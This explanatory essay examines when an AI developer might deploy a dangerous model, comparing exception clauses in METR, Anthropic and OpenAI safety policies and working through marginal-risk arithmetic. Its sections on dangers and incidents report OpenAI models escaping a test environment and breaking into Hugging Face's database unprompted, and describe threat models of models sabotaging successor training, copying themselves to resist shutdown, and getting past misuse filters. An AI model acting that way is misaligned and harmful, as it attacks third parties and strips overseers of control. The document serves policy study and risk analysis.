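# When an AI developer may be justified in deploying a dangerous model

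## What the question asks

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models, and most of them publish a safety policy that sets out what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The default in these policies is not to deploy such a model until the company has reduced the risk enough. Researchers, critics and the companies themselves disagree about whether a company may ever depart from that default. They disagree most about cases where rivals keep going, no government stops them, and one company holding back might leave the world no safer, or even less safe.

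Suppose developer A has finished training a model. In A's tests, the model can guide a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology through making a known pathogen. A's safety policy allows the release of such a model only behind filters that skilled attackers cannot reliably get past, but the testers A hired got past its current filters in two days. A's engineers think they need four months to fix this. Rival B has announced a model about as capable as A's, due in three weeks, with filters that look even weaker. A has proposed that both companies wait, and B has not replied. No law prevents either company from releasing its model. A's sales staff expect to lose several large customers to B if A waits, and the case includes this because real decisions of this kind nearly always involve money. May A release its model now?

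### What makes a model dangerous

A developer, or lab, is a company that trains models at or near the frontier of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how the model responds. Anyone who gets a copy of the file can run the model without the developer's filters, so safety policies address theft as well as misuse by customers.

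The more familiar danger is misuse, where a person gets the model to help with something terrible. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets one threshold at a model that gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using 2021 tools. A's predicament is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons.

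A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Developers now run models as agents, which carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, and an agent with enough access can do damage while doing a task. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers sabotage by a model in heavy use inside an AI company. Such a model might tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, described a different route in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), where a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles might become impractical to shut down.

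That was an illustration, but by July 2026 there were also actual incidents. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skill and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running without their usual guardrails. The break-in fell far short of a catastrophe, but the models had attacked a real third party without any human ordering it.

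AI developers' policies differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic. OpenAI uses the term "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic refers to catastrophic risk and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. An attack that killed five thousand people would clearly meet OpenAI's definition but might not count as catastrophic under Anthropic's policy. A's model, which could contribute to an epidemic, is a concern under both policies.

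A model is dangerous if, with the safeguards actually in place, it carries a real chance of contributing to catastrophe. Safeguards are whatever lowers the risk, such as misuse filters, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and protection of the weights. Better safeguards can make a dangerous model tolerable without changing its weights. A's four months of engineering could do this, though some risk would remain. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers who fed a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards still succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries, according to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. Newer safeguards may do better.

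### Public and internal deployment

Deploying a model means putting it to use, and a public launch is one way to do that. Developers also deploy models internally, to their own staff and on their own systems, often well before customers see them.

Public deployment makes a model available to a very large number of people whom the developer cannot vet, and most of the misuse risk comes from this. If one user in ten million wants to make a pathogen, a product with enough users will reach that person. Withdrawing the product later would not take away what somebody has already learned from it.

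With internal deployment, the users are few and known, and the risk comes from what the model can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, where models run in sealed-off environments, from internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that post, explains that employees at the internal stage can give the model wider internet access and access to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, which raises the risk. Transformer adds that researchers often work with versions that lack the public guardrails, so a malicious insider or an intruder would have a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version.

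Safety policies have begun to match safeguards to these two settings. For models with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI's framework requires protection against misuse before external deployment, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. Google DeepMind (2025) used to require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is manageable, only before external launches. It now also requires one before large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. The law is less strict. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use but, as Transformer points out, sets no minimum standard for managing it.

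For A, this means that "don't release" and "don't deploy" are different decisions, because A could keep the model from customers and still give it to a thousand of its own engineers. If the only worry is novices making pathogens, keeping it from customers removes most of the danger. If the worry is sabotage or escape, the danger starts when the engineers get the model. The danger of escape can start even earlier, during testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

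### The default rule

In September 2023, METR set out the pattern behind most safety policies. A developer names the capabilities that would be too dangerous under its current protections, and the protections it would need for them. It tests for those capabilities as it goes and pauses if they appear before the protections are in place. In METR's version of A's case, a developer that could not stop users from getting help with bioweapons would have to refrain from deploying the model, "including internally".

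*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the same logic in terms of risk management. A policy contains pairs of thresholds, one for danger and one for safeguards. If a measure of danger reaches the first threshold, a measure of the safeguards must reach the second. If the developer cannot achieve this, it pauses development or deployment until it can. A has reached the first threshold of a pair but has not reached the second.

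OpenAI's framework has two capability tiers. A model with "High" capability in biology or hacking, for example, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The rule can apply on suspicion alone. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not reached a final classification of its Astra model when it paused the work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out Critical capability.

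The default is less firm than this summary suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the policies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps, including pausing. The policies also change. The wording above is from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

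Anthropic has moved furthest from the original pattern. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so the policy now permits a pause where it once required one. OpenAI kept its obligation but added an exception clause (a passage that lets a developer go ahead with weaker safeguards than its policy otherwise requires) that applies if a rival releases first.

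### Acceptable, justified, excused, predictable

Someone who defends A's release may be making any of four different claims, and people arguing about this topic often switch between them.

They may mean that the risk is acceptable in itself, so A could run the model even if B did not exist. Risk managers call the limit a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest combination of probability and severity of harm that an organisation will take on. Capability tests and filter scores are only proxies for that limit, and a sensible policy leaves a margin between the requirements and the limit, so a model can fail a requirement and still fall under the limit. For example, A's filters might narrowly miss the required score, while further tests show that the model helps a novice hardly more than a library would. But developers rarely state a limit, so outsiders have to infer it from what a company chooses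 to release. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies on this point, and all of them scored below 25%.

They may instead concede that the risk is too high but say that taking it is justified because everything else A could do would be worse. For example, they might argue that A's model could help a terrorist, but that hospitals that get it now can prepare for the attacks B's model will make possible, and will save more lives than A endangers. This claim needs far more evidence than the first because it depends on what happens if A waits. It involves marginal risk, which is the risk that A's action adds to what would exist without it. Justifying the deployment also does not make the model safe. METR said in 2023 that a developer that goes ahead because of what others are doing should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe.

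An excuse is weaker than a justification. If A is excused, it acted wrongly but deserves less blame, or none. For example, A might be excused if its directors released the model because a government threatened them with prison. Criminal law makes a similar distinction between self-defence, which commonly makes an act right, and duress, which leaves the act wrong but excuses the person who gave way. The difference matters to other developers because a justification would also permit any developer in A's position, including B, to do the same, while an excuse would not.

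Last, a release may be merely predictable. For example, anyone who followed the industry could have forecast that A would release its model, because its investors would replace any chief executive who waited. Such a forecast can help a legislator decide whether to rely on voluntary promises, but it doesn't settle what A ought to do.

A single remark can express several of these at once. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". That could be a claim that going ahead does less harm than waiting, or a forecast that no company will wait. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, which looks like a forecast. It was too strong, at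 least for short delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself delayed its newest model that November to strengthen safeguards, although six weeks is much shorter than A's four months.

When Anthropic revised its policy, it changed the question it was answering as well as loosening the answer. By the company's own account, the old policy aimed to bring its models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Under the new one, Anthropic publishes regular reports on whether the risks of its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world".

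### Two answers

One answer is that A may sometimes go ahead. The overall risk depends on what all developers do together, and on this view a careful company that drops out leaves the least careful in the lead and loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic gives this as the reason for its 2026 rewrite. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful AI company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company, because others copy its practices. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he also wants the whole industry to slow down. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. People who give this answer usually attach conditions, and do not say that A may release whenever B does.

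The other answer is that A must wait, whatever B does. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) hold that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", any more than drug makers are, and that a plan for dangerous models must include refusing to release them. Stelling and colleagues warn that if developers measure their risk against their competitors', standards could fall across the industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic breaking its earlier commitments as much as to the risk. People had relied on those commitments, he argues, and walking them back made later trust and coordination harder, both between labs and with governments. On this view, A should respond to B's launch by raising the alarm and pressing for rules that bind both companies, and should not deploy its own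 model until the filters work.

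## The exception clauses in developers' safety policies

If A's safety policy has an exception clause, whether A may release its model under that policy depends on the clause's conditions. The clause may require that B has already launched, or only that B is about to. It may require proof that B's filters are weak, or only that A believes they are. METR proposed wording for such a clause in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI have written their own. The conditions have changed a lot since then, and Anthropic's 2026 rule differs so much from its first one that "exception" no longer describes it well.

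### METR's proposal

When METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the default rule, it saw that the rule might slow down only cautious developers, so it suggested writing some flexibility into safety policies. A developer could keep scaling (making its models more capable) beyond what its rules allowed if it believed that the risk from other developers' scaling was unacceptably high. It would first have to exhaust its other ways of preventing that risk, including advocating intensively for regulation.

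Under this clause, the developer would warn its staff, board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe. It would have to describe the catastrophic risk as immediate and as coming partly from its own systems. It would also keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

A does not qualify, because it has not come close to exhausting the alternatives. It has sent B one proposal, had no reply, and has not approached a government. The duty to confess is probably the most useful requirement, because a chief executive who must write to the authorities that the company's work is unsafe has a strong reason to check whether going ahead is necessary.

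METR set no standard of evidence for the developer's belief about its rivals. It also set no minimum level of safeguards, although it expected rigorous testing to continue and protective measures to take priority. It did not say who had to approve the decision, and it did not require the developer to tell the public. The developer also did not have to show that its own scaling would make anyone safer.

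### Anthropic's emergency clause

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy in the same month, September 2023, and thanked ARC Evals for its advice, but its clause was much narrower. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if, for example, "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless somebody stopped it. AI also had to be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible. The clause was part of the rules for updating the policy, so the board would have to approve the loosening after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company.

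A could not use this clause, because B is a commercial competitor with poor filters and A would not stop B by selling its own model. Someone who breaks a rule out of necessity normally has to show that breaking it prevents the greater harm. Anthropic's condition that AI must help with the defence came close to requiring this, and no later clause does so as plainly.

Anthropic graded models by the risk they added to a baseline that could change over time. If defences against biological attack improved, for example, a model might need weaker safeguards than before. But Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models in the baseline, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It said that a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make the same risk acceptable from its own. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training or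 a long delay before deployment.

### The footnote in version 2.2

By May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect, the clause was a footnote that an ordinary competitor's actions could trigger. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

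Anthropic's clause is much easier to satisfy. The rival doesn't have to be a rogue state, the catastrophe doesn't have to be imminent, and Anthropic's model doesn't have to help prevent it. Because a forecast is enough and B's model is due in three weeks, A could say that B is about to pass the threshold, lower its own requirement for filters, acknowledge the danger and start lobbying. A would still need to argue that B's weak filters posed a serious risk to the world, but Anthropic set no standard of evidence for that argument and no limit on how far the safeguards could fall. Anthropic also assumed that the rival's behaviour would make its own contribution to the risk small, which a developer ought to have to show.

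Under the same policy, Anthropic did not count rivals' newer models when it measured danger, though it could consider them when deciding what to do about the result. To decide whether a model had reached the threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic compared what an attacker could do with the model to what the attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. It fixed the date so that it could see how much risk the current generation of models was creating.

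Anthropic attached the footnote to its procedure for changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) would propose the change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Trust.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI had published its own clause a month earlier, in April 2025, under the heading "Marginal risk". OpenAI starts from the possibility that another frontier developer will develop or release a system with High or Critical capability and fail to give it comparable safeguards. That could raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

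1. It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote because a forecast about a rival is not enough. What the rival must have done isn't entirely clear, since the framework covers a rival that "might develop or release" such a system, while OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced it, mentions only a release. The difference matters for A because B has a model but has not launched it. Under the post's wording, A has to wait at least three weeks. The framework might allow A to go ahead now if A could rigorously confirm how weak B's filters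 are before anyone outside B has used them, which seems hard.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose B's filters stop half of all skilled attempts to get round them. A could meet the requirement with filters that stop 55%, even if its policy had previously demanded 95%. If B had no filters, almost any filter would be enough. Protection therefore depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk, and how much protection that judgement provides depends on whether marginal risk is a sound measure. OpenAI also left out two requirements that METR had wanted, to exhaust the alternatives before using the clause and to press for regulation.

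Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause does cover Critical systems as well as High ones. A rival's release would change the level of safeguards that OpenAI requires, but OpenAI still could not release a Critical model with no safeguards.

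OpenAI names no special approver for an adjustment, so its general rules apply. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, although the chief executive also answers for lost customers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, cannot block the decision by delaying. A board committee can review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

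Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's ordinary safeguard reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The exception clause's four conditions do not apply to these reviews. OpenAI could therefore conclude that safeguards which would once have been too weak are now sufficient because a similar model is already on the market, and it would not have to make the public acknowledgement that is the clause's best feature. It does promise to publish its reasons for major deployments, so a careful reader might still notice the change.

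### The 2026 reversal

Anthropic's earlier policies began with a duty to hold back and then described circumstances that might lift it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. If it could not then show that its safeguards were good enough, it would restrict deployment and further scaling.

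Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general duty. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to a delay in two situations, both involving a model it calls "highly capable".

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.

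In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then at least match those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does. If a competitor only introduces one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not commit to delaying.

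Suppose Anthropic has trained a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Under the newer version of its policy, it must wait if no rival is close. If rivals are close and all demonstrably careful, it must wait until it is as careful as they are. It has made no promise to wait if even one close rival is careless, or if it can't tell how careful its rivals are. Version 2.2 required it to hold back in all four cases, though a footnote allowed an exception where a rival was careless.

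Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its judgement. This is probably the most important case. One secretive competitor could be enough to prevent Anthropic from having strong evidence about all its competitors. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to establish that its own safeguards were adequate before it went ahead. Now anyone who wants to hold it to a delay has to establish facts about every serious competitor, using information that is mostly held inside those companies.

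The term "highly capable" narrows the promise further, because it covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, to about double its expected rate, for reasons that probably include the automation of research. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. A model like A's, which is dangerous because of its biological knowledge, could fall outside both delay commitments.

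Anthropic has a separate plan for such models, which it expects to follow regardless of what its rivals do. Under this plan, it will maintain or improve its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons, including filters at least as robust as the first ones it introduced for this purpose. B's launch would therefore not be a reason for A to weaken its filters. But the plan does not provide for a delay. If Anthropic's practice departs from the safeguards it has described, it says it must track and report the departure and should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

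Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ more where the danger is greater. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause mass harm, even by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threats, and tell policymakers about them.

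Anthropic gave practical reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had not settled whether models had crossed some thresholds, which weakened its case that others should act. US politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, said that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

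That is a reasonable objection to promising the impossible, but it applies mainly to the highest levels of capability. Anthropic reports that it put the earlier protections against biological and chemical weapons in place on its own, at reasonable cost, and those are the protections it has kept. The reasons also don't settle whether Anthropic was entitled to withdraw a promise that others had relied on.

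### Explanation in place of a pause

Anthropic has replaced its general duty to hold back with a duty to explain. It must issue Risk Reports, which cover risks and benefits, every three to six months. It also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This promise keeps part of the admission METR described and extends it to the public.

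If Anthropic judges that the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must set out the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. In A's case, losing customers to B would not by itself meet any of these requirements, although a company could still describe its revenue as a way to pay for safety research.

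Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and inform the board and the Trust afterwards. But if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. None of the other clauses gives a body outside the company such a veto.

The veto has weak points. Anthropic itself judges whether marginal risk played a major role. The board and the Trust approve the report, not the launch, and because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, they could end up approving the reasoning for a model that customers already use. Anthropic requires external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, or when the Trust asks for it. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report. Anthropic now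 has to give it to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

The clauses compare as follows.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | Safeguards kept | Who approves | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk | The developer's belief, and exhausted alternatives | No minimum, but testing continues | Nobody named | Notice to staff, board and authorities that its scaling is unsafe |
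| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | A reckless bad actor makes global catastrophe likely and imminent, and AI can help stop it | A "compelling case" | No minimum | Board, after consulting the Trust; governments consulted | The case for loosening, as far as possible |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a judgement that overall risk does not meaningfully rise | More protective than the rival's | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | The adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are stronger |
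| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | No standard set | No minimum | Board, after consulting the Trust | The overall level of risk, including its own |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | None needed to go ahead outside the two delay situations; extra steps if industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk is part of the case | Comparison with competitors, and an account of benefits | Those in the company's own plan | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | A Risk Report, with redactions |

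### Use of the clauses so far

In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it fears, in which one developer's pause makes the world less safe, "has not yet arisen", though it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic was anticipating the problem when it dropped its general duty to hold back. The change was less urgent than it would have been in an emergency, but Anthropic could explain the new rule before a particular launch depended on it.

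OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, which would show that the company had used it. For Astra, the model that OpenAI suspected of Critical hacking ability, the company instead called for stronger safeguards. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI on 1 September 2026, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said that the model needed more protection. To use the clause for Astra, OpenAI would have had to confirm that another developer had a comparable model with weaker safeguards. If another developer's model influenced OpenAI's ordinary review of safeguards, that would be much harder to detect, because OpenAI need not announce it as an exception.

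OpenAI's clause may not survive the rewrite of its framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day, said that the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra had made the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. OpenAI tightened some requirements before the new framework was ready. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, although it adds about 20% to the computing they need.

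In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it gave Astra that rating but still linked to the April 2025 announcement, so the model seems to have reached Critical before the framework was updated. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

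## Absolute risk, marginal risk and the claim that others will do it anyway

The later exception clauses all rely on one claim, that the developer's own model will add little to a danger the world already faces. This marginal risk is a difference between two probabilities:

Marginal risk = P(catastrophe if the developer deploys) − P(catastrophe if it does not)

Absolute risk is the probability of catastrophe that a developer's model carries, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the amount that deploying the model adds to the risk the world already faces. If developer A's model carries an absolute risk of 2% and nobody else has anything like it, deployment raises the world's risk from 0% to 2%, so the marginal risk is also 2 percentage points. The two figures differ when other developers have already created a similar danger, because the world then faces some risk even if A waits. That risk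 is the baseline, and A's estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on how A calculates it.

### The choice of baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that developers could use, including what people can do without AI, the state of the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The marginal risk of A's model would depend on the baseline. The model might help a novice far more than the internet of 2023 did, slightly more than A's last model does, and no more than B's model will.

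Some kind of baseline is hard to avoid. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure their probability directly, but a developer can test whether novices get further with a model than with a search engine. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often call such tests uplift studies. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, also uses marginal risk to decide which dangers belong in a safety policy. According to its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), safety policies are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Few people would object to that standard if the existing tools are textbooks and search engines.

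The dispute is whether the baseline of existing tools should include other dangerous AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of safety policies found that developers were inconsistent about which one they meant. A reader who sees "no significant marginal risk" in a developer's report may therefore not know whether the model adds little risk beyond pre-AI technology or is merely no worse than other dangerous models.

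Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety policies in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. They think this is unusual. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they do so to make sure that a new system is at least as safe overall. An aviation company would be unlikely to persuade its regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest precedent they offer is research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. Unlike AI developers, however, those laboratories are strictly regulated.

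### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have a model with a 2% absolute risk of causing a catastrophe, and four have already deployed theirs. The marginal risk of deploying the fifth depends on how a catastrophe would happen.

If the danger is misuse, and misusers can switch freely between models, the first release creates the whole 2% risk. A terrorist who already has four suitable models gains nothing from a fifth, so the fifth release leaves the total at 2%, or barely above it if switching takes a little effort.

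If each model is an independent source of failure, for example because each might escape its developer's control, the chance that at least one of the five causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. With four models it is about 7.8%, so the fifth adds about 1.8 percentage points, nearly its full absolute risk of 2%.

Many real dangers probably lie between these. Suppose all five developers use the same training method, and there is a 1% chance that the method is unsafe and any model made with it causes a catastrophe. Each model also has a separate 1% chance of failing for reasons of its own. Each model then carries a risk of about 2%, but the fifth adds about 1 percentage point to the total risk.

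| Models deployed | Total risk if misusers can switch freely | Total risk if half of each model's risk is shared | Total risk if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

Even where misusers can switch freely between models, only a developer that deploys after another can say it added no risk. The first to deploy creates the whole risk. B has not launched yet, so A will be first if it releases now.

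### Which dangers fit the argument

The claim that others will do it anyway is strongest when the risk is misuse, as in A's worry about pathogens. But Williams and colleagues argue that even then, if the models are equally capable, the claim holds only if misusers know that the rival's model will help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because misusers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths than by using either alone.

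The first two conditions could easily fail for A. Suppose A is widely known and B is a small company that sells mostly to banks. A would-be poisoner with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology may never have heard of B and may already have an account with A. If A releases its model with weak filters, that person gets help they would not have gotten from B's model.

The argument that others will do it anyway applies poorly to accidents. If developer A's model gives some of its users dangerous medical advice and developer B releases a model with the same fault, B's model harms B's users without reducing the harm to A's users. The total harm grows with the number of people exposed.

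The argument that others will deploy anyway applies least well to loss of control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double the probability. Escaped models might also exchange code and strategies, in which case the second would add more than its own absolute risk. The same reasoning applies to sabotage inside a company. If company A gives its model access to A's research systems, the chance that the model tampers with A's next model is the same whether or not company B has launched a model.

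These failures may not be independent. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes the whole concept of marginal risk, but concedes that developers use similar technology, so their models may all be safe or all be unsafe. If the risk came entirely from one shared flaw, the fifth model would add no risk, as with misuse. But developers also make their own mistakes. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment that other companies' models were not in.

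The post also argues that, with between three and ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter showed that this can be wrong. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, each has only a 10% chance of making it safe enough, and the first AI built determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is 89.3%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds less than 3 points. The post's author accepted the correction, which shows that a developer's marginal risk can look smallest when the total risk is highest.

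### Rivals who respond

The example so far assumes that the four other developers behave the same way whatever the fifth does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) builds this assumption into its definition of marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that the company's own risks are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risk from developer B's model is unavoidable in this sense if B would launch whatever developer A does, and A can then treat that model as part of the baseline. But if B would have waited had A waited, B's launch is partly a consequence of A's decision, and A has to count the risk from it against releasing.

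For example, suppose B's directors have privately decided to delay if A does, because they don't want to be the only company selling such a model. A doesn't know this and releases its model, and B follows. A had estimated the marginal risk of its release as zero because it assumed B's model would be on the market anyway, but if A had waited, neither model would have been on the market.

The same problem arises when developers rely on forecasts of each other's releases. Five developers could each predict that the other four will release and conclude that its own model adds nothing. All five would then release, making all five predictions correct. Under Meta's February 2025 policy, as Williams and colleagues describe it, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, two equally dangerous models could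 each keep the other below the threshold, although Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

A rival that is on track to release a model has also not released it yet. Anthropic's 2025 footnote allowed the company to act on a forecast that a rival would release, which is a bad idea because launches are sometimes delayed. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will launch on time with weak filters, then even with perfect switching, A's release adds 30% of 2%, or 0.6 percentage points, to the risk. Even if B's launch were certain, A would still be responsible for any harm its model caused in the three weeks before that launch.

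A developer that waits for the rival's launch still has to complete the three steps that Williams and colleagues describe: showing that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Developers struggle to establish how dangerous even their own models are, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, since some of them aren't visible from outside and rivals may keep them secret.

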